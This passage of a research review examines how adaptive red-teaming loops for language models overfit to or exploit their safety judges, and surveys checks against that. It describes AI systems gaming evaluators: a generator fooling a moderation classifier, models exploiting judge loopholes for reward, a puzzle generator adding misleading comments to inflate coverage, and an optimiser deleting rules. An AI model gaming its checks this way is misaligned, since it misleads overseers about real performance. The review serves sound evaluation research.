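False alarms also changed which attack looked best. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack.

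### How much the coin flip proves

The near-chance accuracy applies only to responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged. The study left out plain refusals, which make up most responses and which any judge can recognise. A judge that correctly marks 9,500 plain refusals as safe and guesses on 500 other responses would have an overall accuracy of 97.5%. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) found that the same HarmBench classifier agreed with people on 90% of 596 labelled responses, and the exclusion of refusals probably explains much of the difference. The flagged responses still matter most to an adaptive loop, because the loop builds its next tests from them.

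The same filter weakens the finding that harm stayed flat. An attack could get 10 flags in its first 1,000 attempts and 200 in its last 1,000, with half of the flags real in each case. The average harm among flagged responses would be unchanged, but there would be 20 times as many real failures. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the filter probably removed most refusals, so that harm was already fairly high at the start. Their result suggests that later successes were no more harmful than earlier ones, but the attacks may still have produced more of them.

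The judges' scores also did not rise consistently as the attacks progressed, which is some evidence against the idea that the attacks were learning to exploit these judges. But the filter may have hidden a rise here too, and a search might exploit the judge that guides it without fooling other judges.

The correction for Best-of-N may be too harsh. Multiplying by precision is right if each successful request has one flagged response. But if 30% of flags are real and a request has five flags, the chance that at least one is real is 83%, assuming the errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues also show that more flags on a request make a real failure more likely. Best-of-N's drop from first to last shows how much a ranking can depend on the judge, but it doesn't show that Best-of-N is the weakest attack.

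The published numbers also conflict. The abstract gives 6,642 labels and the introduction 6,442, though the two groups of labels add up to 6,642. A bigger discrepancy is that the paper reports 1,437 flagged responses, or 78%, as harmful, but 1,437 is 22% of the total. The share of StrongREJECT's flags that were false alarms is nearly four in five if the count is right, or about one in five if the percentage is right. The paper also says there were fewer responses at each higher level of harm, which fits the count better. The judges' average accuracy is 57% in the text and 53% in a caption.

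The comparison between attacks that use a judge's feedback and attacks that don't is also unclear. Schwinn and colleagues classify PAIR as independent of judge feedback, but describe it as refining prompts using feedback from a safety judge. If their version of PAIR did use that feedback, it can't serve as a judge-free baseline.

Some of the judges' apparent errors may come from different definitions of failure. The annotators rated willingness to comply, so they could label a response harmful even if its instructions wouldn't work. A judge that checks for usable harmful content would label the same response harmless, which is correct under its own definition.

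The study gives good reason to distrust unreviewed flags from heavily optimised tests. It is weaker evidence that optimisation caused the false alarms, because direct prompting also produced many hard-to-judge responses. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) also offers some evidence that optimisation can work despite a flawed judge. After a correction based on human labels, a method trained on a judge's scores still produced more real harm than its untrained starting point, though a single author did the labelling.

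### A search that fooled its own judge

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) gives a more direct example, a safety-testing tool that uses an evolutionary search to fill a grid with harmful prompts. Each of the 100 cells combines one category of harm with one style of attack, such as criminal planning with role play. A language model adapts an existing prompt to a new cell, and the program keeps whichever prompt works best there. The paper mentions the danger of a search exploiting its evaluator, but does not report that this happened to the team.

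Samvelyan later described this problem for Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of first-hand accounts of unexpected AI behaviour. The first version of the search tried to maximise a classifier's estimated probability that a response was unsafe. The mutated prompts became so unlike ordinary text that neither the target nor the classifier handled them reliably. The classifier began to flag safe responses as unsafe, and the search favoured the prompts that caused these mistakes. The archive filled with prompts that didn't elicit unsafe responses, so the team switched to a judge that compares two responses.

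Keeping only the highest-scoring prompt in each cell can make this worse. A false alarm that scores 0.99 displaces a real failure that scores 0.9, and the search then generates new prompts from the false alarm. The account gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many of the prompts were useless or how quickly the problem developed. But it is a first-hand report of the whole sequence in a safety test, from the classifier's mistakes to a search that produced more of them.

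Dharna and colleagues also describe a model that inflated a measure of variety. A system called ACES wrote programming puzzles, and a second model sorted them into an archive by the skills they required. In an experiment that started with only three puzzles, the generator began adding comments that described simple code as involving advanced skills. The sorting model labeled the puzzles with those skills, so the archive appeared to cover many skills when it didn't. A safety evaluation that uses a model to sort failures by type could overstate its coverage in the same way.

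In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI trained a test generator against GPT-4 Turbo, using scores from OpenAI's moderation classifier as the reward for successful attacks. By that classifier's scores, 96% of the resulting attacks succeeded. When a second set of graders checked whether each response to the same attacks did the specific harmful thing its test called for, the success rate was 0%.

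The gap shows how completely a generator can adapt to one grader without meeting another's criteria. The flagged responses might still have been harmful in some other way, since the generator had learned to write nearly the same attack whatever the goal. When Beutel and colleagues gave the goal-specific graders half the weight in judging success, the generators still mostly optimized for the moderation score and met the specific goals only 3% to 15% of the time. The researchers warn that a generator can succeed by finding weaknesses in the grader instead of the target, and call this an open problem.

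### Learning the judge's favoured wording

Outside safety testing, it is often easier to check whether a rising score reflects a real improvement. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) reports on several months of running loops that rewrote the instructions of AI agents, most of which reviewed contracts and other legal documents. A language model proposed each change, and judges helped score the results.

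One judge compared the agent's explanation of a contract problem with a human reviewer's and gave heavy weight to certain terms. The optimiser rewrote the agent's instructions so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent's precision in finding defects did not change. The exact figures are uncertain because the test sets that used this kind of judge had fewer than 20 cases each, and Wahi reports single runs.

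The optimiser found the judge's preferred words without being given them. Wahi distinguishes this from cases where a loop follows an error already built into its scoring. In one such case, faulty software had labelled some contract violations acceptable. When the agent correctly reported that tax clauses were missing, the judge followed the wrong label and marked the report as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which turned the wrong label into a lasting fault in the agent.

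Faults in the software around a judge can also mislead a loop. In another of Wahi's loops, the optimiser was meant to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5, but it replaced the judge's rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program could then no longer read the judge's output and silently recorded a 3 for everything. Since 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the loop selected the broken prompt.

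A safety test can contain built-in errors of this kind. If STELLAR's judge applied its instructions literally and flagged every response except refusals, the search would have favoured mild questions that the target could answer harmlessly.

Wahi's optimiser could dictate the agent's wording, whereas a test generator writes only the user's side of the conversation. The generator can still ask the target for the words the judge checks for, like the trained generator that made targets say "I made a mistake". It may be able to exploit the judge even more easily if the judge reads the whole conversation, as Petri's and Bloom's judges do, because its own messages can influence the verdict.

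### Which loopholes a loop finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a loop never exploits. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which weakness a model would exploit first. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to solve maths problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Some judges accept answers that contain no solution at all, such as a lone opening bracket or the words "Thought process:".

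Training can reinforce such a trick only if the model happens to produce it and the judge then accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculated each trick's exposure, the number of times it would earn a reward in one training step:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses per step (256 in this study), p is the share of the model's responses that use the trick, and FPR is the share of those responses that the judge accepts. If the model uses a trick in 4% of its responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the trick is rewarded about six times per step. If the judge accepts another trick 90% of the time but the model uses it in only 0.3% of its responses, that trick is rewarded less than once per step.

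To separate the two factors, Lyu and colleagues planted 14 tricks in the model's earlier training data at different frequencies, and varied which tricks were common across starting models. They then ran the training against seven judges. The model began to exploit a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the first trick it exploited was always the one with the highest exposure. That trick was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of the 12 runs, and the one the model used most often in only two.

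Before ten further runs, Lyu and colleagues also recorded predictions, based on exposure, of which trick would come first. They were right in all six runs with only two planted tricks and in three of the four runs in which a rule blocked one trick. In the two runs where the rule blocked the trick that had previously come first, another trick replaced it, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later than before.

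A more accurate judge was not always safer. One judge was about 98% accurate on the model's ordinary answers, but the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. Another was about 93% accurate, and the model exploited it in one of three. The first judge was wrong more often than the second on the planted tricks.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. Honest attempts at these problems seldom earned a reward, so the training method gave an accepted trick about 2.6 times as much weight as it did on easy problems. Something similar may happen when an adaptive loop tests a well-defended model. If real failures are rare, false alarms may be almost the only successes the loop can learn from.

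The study covers one small model, maths problems and tricks that the researchers had planted. When they planted none, the model used the tricks in only 19 of about 175,000 responses, and exploited none of them during 300 steps of training. A short adaptive run may likewise never find a judge's worst weakness. But the chance of finding it grows with the number of tests, and a test generator that writes varied prompts will try many things that its target wouldn't produce unprompted.

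### Real failures that the judge misses

A judge can also steer a loop away from real failures by missing them. Gao compared four judges with the majority verdict of three human annotators on 596 responses:

| Judge | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 84% | 97% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier was trained for this task, while the other three are small general-purpose models that Gao used as judges. Gao didn't tune their instructions or test any of the large proprietary models that evaluators often use, so the low figures don't apply to language models in general. They do show that precision alone can be misleading. Someone who reviewed only the flags from Qwen2.5 7B would uphold 94% of them and might conclude that the judge was excellent, although it had missed 83% of the harmful responses.

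Suppose the chatbot indirectly endorses the spoon in 30% of tests with a nervous host, perhaps saying that it is no expert but that the spoon should keep the wine lively. The judge flags only 6% of these failures. With a wine merchant, the chatbot says a plain "yes" in 5% of tests, and the judge flags 97% of them. Ignoring false alarms, the judge flags 1.8% of tests with the host and 4.9% of those with the merchant. The loop will therefore concentrate on merchants, although the chatbot fails six times as often with hosts.

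Running each test several times helps if the judge's misses are random. A judge with 17% recall would then have a 61% chance of flagging at least one of five real failures. But if the judge misses a failure because of how the response is written, it will probably miss similar responses too. Gao found that adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful response often made the three small judges pass responses they had previously flagged, though it had little effect on the trained classifier. Some judges could therefore pass a target that apologises or hedges while complying, and a loop that relied on them would move on to testing something else.

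Wahi saw a similar weakness in a judge of code quality. The judge gave a tidy-looking service 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The service never released some of the memory it used and would eventually crash. A loop that used this judge to search for bad code would tend to miss bad code that was neatly written.

Missed failures are harder to notice than false alarms because people who review the flagged responses will see the false alarms but not the failures the judge passed. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only flagged responses, so their data can't show how many failures StrongREJECT missed. Coverage figures don't show missed failures either if they count only kinds of failure the judge has flagged at least once.

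## Checks against overfitting to the judge and how well they work

When an adaptive test loop learns to exploit its judge's mistakes, the judge counts those mistakes as successes. Evaluators therefore need verdicts from another source, and the cheapest one is a different judge.

### A judge the search never saw

In this check, one judge guides the search and a held-out judge scores the final results. If the search has only exploited the guiding judge's quirks, the failure rate should fall sharply under the held-out judge, as it did when Beutel and colleagues changed graders.

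Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, applied a version of this check to a test generator that accepts any goal described in plain language. A large model, Qwen3-235B, wrote a rubric of five yes-or-no questions for each goal. A smaller one, Qwen3-8B, then learned by reinforcement learning to write prompts, with a judge's verdict under the rubric as the main reward. The team tested the generator on goals from its training and on new ones:

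| Goals | What scored the replies | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Qwen3-235B with the training rubrics | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| New | Detectors from garak, an open-source security tool | 20.9% | 29.4% |

The gain shrank from 51 points to 8, but the goals changed along with the judge, so the gap can't be put down to the judge alone. Most of the familiar goals involved insults, slurs and other offensive text, while the new ones involved malware and invented software packages. On some new goals, success peaked early in training and then fell, which suggests the generator was overfitting to the familiar goals. The detectors also missed some malicious code because they didn't recognise the programming language, and for some goals they looked for something the prompts never requested.

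Scoring both groups of goals with both kinds of judge would have separated the two explanations. All the goals came from garak, so its detectors could probably have scored the familiar ones too. The 85% figure isn't fully independent of the training judge either, because the larger judge used the same rubrics.

Padmakumar and colleagues found little sign of judge exploitation when they read examples from this generator. They had seen more in earlier experiments with one goal and one detector. The malware detector checked only whether a reply contained code, and the generator learned to ask for a "script for security purposes", which often produced ordinary code. Varied rubrics plausibly make exploitation harder, since a trick must fool many of them to keep scoring well. But the two set-ups also differed in goals and prompts, and the researchers give no counts.

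*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* provides a cleaner test. It used the HarmBench classifier to rescore a method trained on StrongREJECT's scores. The trained method beat its untrained starting point on seven of eight targets and tied on the other, with the largest gain from 28% to 53%. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to StrongREJECT. However, these rates count a success if any of 512 attempts is judged successful, so the classifier had 512 chances to produce a false positive for both the trained and untrained methods.

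A held-out judge can also share the guiding judge's errors, and it will probably misjudge a response that several other judges got wrong. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measured this by giving a fourth judge the responses that three others had all misjudged. Accuracy fell as low as 17%, although the same judges scored between 50% and 60% on the full set.

Rescoring only the flagged results also misses real failures that the guiding judge rejected. In *REPRO* (2026), Qwen3-8B guided the search as the judge, stopped it at the first attack it accepted, and produced the reported success rate of 100%. Rescoring the accepted attacks with other instructions can remove false alarms, but *REPRO* acknowledges that the judge had already selected this set. It recommends using a held-out judge and human labels on a stratified sample, drawn separately from groups such as flagged and unflagged results.

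### Panels of judges

A panel takes the majority verdict or median score of several judges. How much this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate the shared errors.

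Those studies weren't mainly about safety, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same problem with harmful requests. On several requests, the judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Their average scores didn't clearly correlate with human ratings either.

Putting the panel of judges inside the loop may make overfitting worse. Suppose three judges each wrongly flag 5% of safe replies. If their errors are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only 0.7%. But a loop rewarded by the majority verdict moves towards tests on which the judges' errors coincide, and on those tests the majority may be wrong as often as a single judge. At least one judge should therefore be kept out of the loop.

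*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, Dong and colleagues) used Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 as both targets and judges. Each judge scored every reply from 1 (a firm refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A reply counted as a failure if its median score was at least 4 and at least two judges gave it 4 or more. With three judges, these conditions are equivalent, so requiring both adds no extra safeguard.

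Four of the 15 conversations ended in a failure, and all three judges agreed on each one. Across all replies, pairs of judges gave the same score only 41% to 60% of the time. Most disagreements were about whether a refusal was firm or soft, which doesn't affect the failure count. Owiredu-Ashley and colleagues take the unanimous verdicts as a sign of high precision, but nobody labelled the replies by hand, and four cases would be too few to estimate precision anyway. Most usefully, the design records every judge's score, so a reader can see where they disagree.

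### Reading a random sample

Human review doesn't depend on the judges' errors being independent. Suppose a loop runs 10,000 spoon tests and the judge flags 2,000. A reviewer reads 50 randomly chosen flags and confirms 30, so the estimated precision is 60%. At that precision, an estimated 1,200 of the flags are real failures, or 12% of the tests.

With only 50 flags reviewed, the 95% confidence interval for precision runs from 46% to 72%, or about 920 to 1,450 real failures. If the reviewer had read 200 flags and confirmed the same share, the interval would have been 53% to 67%.

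The sample has to be random, because a reviewer who picks the most striking transcripts will probably find more real failures than a typical batch contains. It also helps if the reviewer can't see the judge's score or which method produced each transcript.

This correction covers only false alarms. To estimate missed failures, the reviewer must also read some of the 8,000 unflagged tests. If 2 of 100 sampled tests are failures, the judge missed about 160, and the estimated total rises to 1,360. The estimate of missed failures is very uncertain, with an interval from about 40 to 560.

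Evaluators can also correct the rate using the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR). Rearranging the earlier formula for the flagged rate gives

true failure rate = (flagged rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the two error rates from a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Its confidence intervals reflect the limited size of both the calibration set and the test set.

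The correction fails if the judge behaves differently on the calibration set and the test set. Suppose the judge flags 20% of tests, and calibration on ordinary conversations gave a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. The corrected failure rate is 21%. But if the loop has moved to questions where the FPR is 19%, the true failure rate is 1.4%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that its diagnostics would not detect this kind of mismatch, and that small calibration sets make the corrected estimates unstable.

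The calibration set should therefore come from the tests the loop ended up with, not from a standard benchmark. Chouldechova and colleagues also recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack method, because differences in these errors can make equally safe models appear to differ in safety.

### Requiring several flags

*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. This gives stronger evidence that the target can fail on that request, but it doesn't make any particular flag more reliable.

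A stricter rule counts a test as failed only if the judge flags several of its responses. This works against random errors but not against systematic ones. The table gives the chance that a test counts as failed when the target answers it 100 times:

| Test | At least 1 flag | At least 5 flags |
|---|---|---|
| Target always safe, judge wrongly flags 1% of responses | 63% | 0.3% |
| Target always safe, judge wrongly flags 20% of responses | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
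| Target fails 2% of the time, judge makes no errors | 87% | 5% |

The second row could be one of the earlier history questions, where repetition doesn't help because the judge keeps making the same mistake. In the third row, the rule wrongly discards nearly all tests that expose a rare but real failure.

If a test is flagged once in 100 times, the flag could be a false alarm or a rare failure, and only reading the transcript will show which. Someone looking for rare failures should keep such tests and have a person review them.

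### Comparing responses instead of scoring them

After their search fooled its classifier, the Rainbow Teaming researchers switched to a judge that picks the more harmful of two responses. Their paper compares the two approaches on Llama 2 7B Chat. One version of the search maximised the probability of "unsafe" given by Llama Guard, a safety classifier. The other used a language model to compare each new response with the one already in the archive.

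The score-based version had a higher success rate than the comparison-based version according to Llama Guard, but a lower one according to GPT-4. Samvelyan and colleagues also judged its prompts to be of lower quality. Its scores quickly reached the maximum of 1.0, and the archive rarely changed after that, while the comparison-based version kept finding replacements.

A comparison has no maximum score, which probably helps a search keep improving. Whether comparison itself protects against exploitation is less clear, because the two versions also used different judge models. The language model might have been harder to exploit than Llama Guard even if it had given scores. Comparisons can have systematic errors too. For example, if a judge tends to pick longer responses, the search can win every comparison by making the target write more.

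Comparisons also don't produce a failure rate, because the less safe of two responses may still be harmless. An evaluator therefore needs a separate verdict on the final results.

### Swapping the judge inside the loop

Rescoring corrects the count but can't undo the judge's influence on the search. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which describes an attack carried out over long conversations, points out that a judge's errors change the conversations. It says that measuring this effect would require an experiment that swaps the judge, or human review of complete conversations, and leaves both to future work.

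The Rainbow Teaming comparison comes close to such an experiment for safety, but it changed the form of scoring as well as the judge. The cleanest swaps are in maths, where a program can check the answers. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 models on school maths problems with a judge's approval as the only reward. The judge did not see the correct answers. Wang kept the training method the same and changed the judge. These are the results for the half-billion-parameter model, which solved 33% of a separate set of problems before this training:

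| Judge | Answers accepted before training | Answers accepted after 150 steps | Problems solved after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60% | 91% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68% | 100% | 9% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |

Every judge accepted more answers after training, but the model did not get better at maths with any of them. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge accepted, the model still solved 32% after 150 steps, so the training method alone doesn't explain the large drops.

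Within each family, the larger judge was more robust, but size didn't reliably predict robustness across families. Qwen2.5 7B went from accepting 16% of wrong answers to accepting 47%, while OLMo 2 7B went from 27% to 89%. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start tended to accept fewer wrong answers at the end.

This seems to conflict with Lyu and colleagues' finding that the more accurate of two judges was exploited more often. The kind of exploit may explain the difference. Wang's examples are fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as adding 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. A judge's accuracy on normal answers should predict how well it catches such mistakes. It is a weaker predictor of how well the judge catches tricks such as a lone bracket, which normal answers hardly ever contain.

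Evaluators can test the judge for tricks of that kind before the search begins. xVerify, one of the judges that Lyu and colleagues studied, has only half a billion parameters, but it accepted each of the 14 tricks on at most 0.4% of problems, and no training run that used it ended in exploitation. A safety evaluator could similarly give the judge refusals, gibberish and harmless explanations of dangerous subjects to see which it flags.

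The size of the effect may not carry over to safety searches, because a test generator doesn't write the answers that the judge reads, whereas the trained models in this experiment did. Researchers could repeat the experiment with safety searches by starting several from the same generator and target, giving each a different judge, and having people label a random sample of each search's results.

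### Repairing the judge

Evaluators can also treat the judge as a second target, look for its errors and correct them. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ARES*, did something similar with a reward model, which scores a model's answers during safety training. If the reward model gives high scores to harmful answers, training will encourage them. The method works as follows:

1. A generator combines a topic, persona, goal and tactic into a harmful request. It also writes one harmful answer and one safe answer.
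2. The target answers the request, and a judge scores its answer from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful).
3. The reward model scores the two prepared answers, which shows whether it can recognise the harmful one.
4. The program gives more weight to combinations that exposed failures, and the search continues.
5. The reward model trains on the cases that fooled it. The target then trains with the repaired reward model.

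The search found vulnerabilities in 63.5% of its attempts against the original system and 4.3% after the repair. On HarmBench, the share of safe answers rose from 75% to 95%. The target refused 10% of harmless requests, up from 7%, so the improvement didn't come simply from refusing everything.

However, Liang and colleagues repaired the reward model, not the judge that guided the search. They checked that judge on 100 random cases from the first search. Three researchers agreed with all of its "safe" verdicts and, on average, with 96% of its "unsafe" ones. Verdicts from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, matched 98% of the judge's "safe" verdicts and 97% of its "unsafe" ones.

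This is good agreement for a target that often fails, but it is weak evidence about the judge's accuracy on the repaired system. If the 63.5% were all answers that the judge flagged, and 4% of those flags were wrong, the judge would have wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the safe answers. At that rate, false alarms alone could account for the remaining 4.3%. The calculation is rough, because the discovery rate may also count errors by the reward model and the 4% comes from a small sample. A human review of the second search would show how many of the remaining failures were real.

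The judge's scores were never used directly as a reward in training the target, which reduces the risk that the target learned the judge's quirks. But a judge with the same instructions also scored the safety benchmarks, so those results don't rule out failures that the judge misses.

Sometimes the best fix is to change what the judge sees. In the puzzle-writing system ACES, the generator's comments misled the model that sorted puzzles by skill. Dharna and colleagues report that the developers fixed this by showing the sorting model only the code. Safety judges often need the user's messages for context, but they don't need the generator's notes about its goal. An evaluator can also score some replies with and without the earlier messages to see whether the generator's wording changes the verdict.

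Rewriting the judge's instructions can overfit the judge to the cases it was tuned on. Wahi describes a judge tuned on 15 code repositories until it matched the human labels on 80% of them. On the full set of 54, it matched 51.9%. If the full set included the original 15, it matched about 41% of the other 39. Evaluators should therefore test a revised judge on cases that weren't used to revise it, and use it to rescore earlier rounds before comparing them with later ones. They should also expect the next search to find different errors, as happened when Lyu and colleagues blocked one trick and another took its place.

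### Reruns and a non-adaptive control

After the search ends, evaluators can freeze the tests it found and rerun them to get fresh responses. This removes the effects of regression to the mean and random errors by the judge, but not the judge's systematic errors, so reruns still need a held-out judge or a human reviewer.

Measuring how much the feedback contributed requires a non-adaptive control, in which the same generator writes tests without seeing any results. Reruns don't measure this. *Red-TTT* (2026) combines such a control with a held-out judge. Its generator produced eight prompts in each of 15 rounds and updated its weights between rounds. The control used the same generator without the updates and also sent the target 120 queries. Gemini 3 Flash, which had no part in the training reward, then rescored the results under HarmBench's rubric and a second rubric that also required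 a harmful response to be relevant and useful.

The adaptive version kept its lead over the control on every target under both rubrics, and the control beat the starting point. All the success rates fell under stricter judging. A held-out judge can therefore support the claim that adaptation helped even when the absolute rate remains uncertain. But the comparison matched queries, not compute, because only the adaptive version used compute to update the generator. The control could have used that compute to try more prompts.

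Liang and colleagues also compared adaptive with uniform sampling by training the target on the results of each and then measuring its safety. It gave safe answers to 95% of HarmBench requests after adaptive sampling and 88% after uniform sampling. This suggests that the adaptive search found more useful training examples, though not necessarily more kinds of failure.

For attacks that draw many responses, the repeated sampling of unaltered requests that Chouldechova and colleagues used is a simpler control.

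### What an evaluation should report

Each of these checks depends on details that a single success rate leaves out. An evaluator who publishes the following lets readers apply the checks themselves:

| What to report | What a reader can check |
|---|---|
| The definition of a failure, with borderline examples, and the judge's model, version, instructions and threshold | Whether the judge measures what the evaluators say it does |
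| Which judges guided the search, selected the results and scored them | Whether the final score is independent of the search |
| The flagged rate in each round, from the guiding judge and a held-out judge | Whether the guiding judge's count rises while the other stays flat |
| How many flags people reviewed and confirmed, and how they chose them, for each target, method and stage of the search | The precision and its uncertainty |
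| How many unflagged results people reviewed, and how many were failures | How much the judge missed |
| The number of responses per test and the number of flags that count as a failure | Whether false alarms could have accumulated |
| The frozen tests and their results on fresh responses | Whether the failures recur |
| A non-adaptive control, with the queries and total compute for both versions | How much the feedback contributed |
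| Any change to the judge during the run, with earlier rounds rescored | Whether results from different rounds are comparable |

Evaluators may have to withhold the most dangerous prompts and replies, but they can still publish every verdict and human label under an anonymous test number.

For the spoon tests, suppose the adaptive loop flagged 2,000 of 10,000 tests, and a non-adaptive control with the same total compute flagged 500. Reviewers who didn't know which run each transcript came from checked 50 flagged tests from each, and confirmed 30 from the adaptive loop and 40 from the control. The adaptive loop produced four times as many flags, but after correcting for precision, the estimates are 1,200 failures (920 to 1,450) for the loop and 400 (335 to 445) for the control, or about three times as many.
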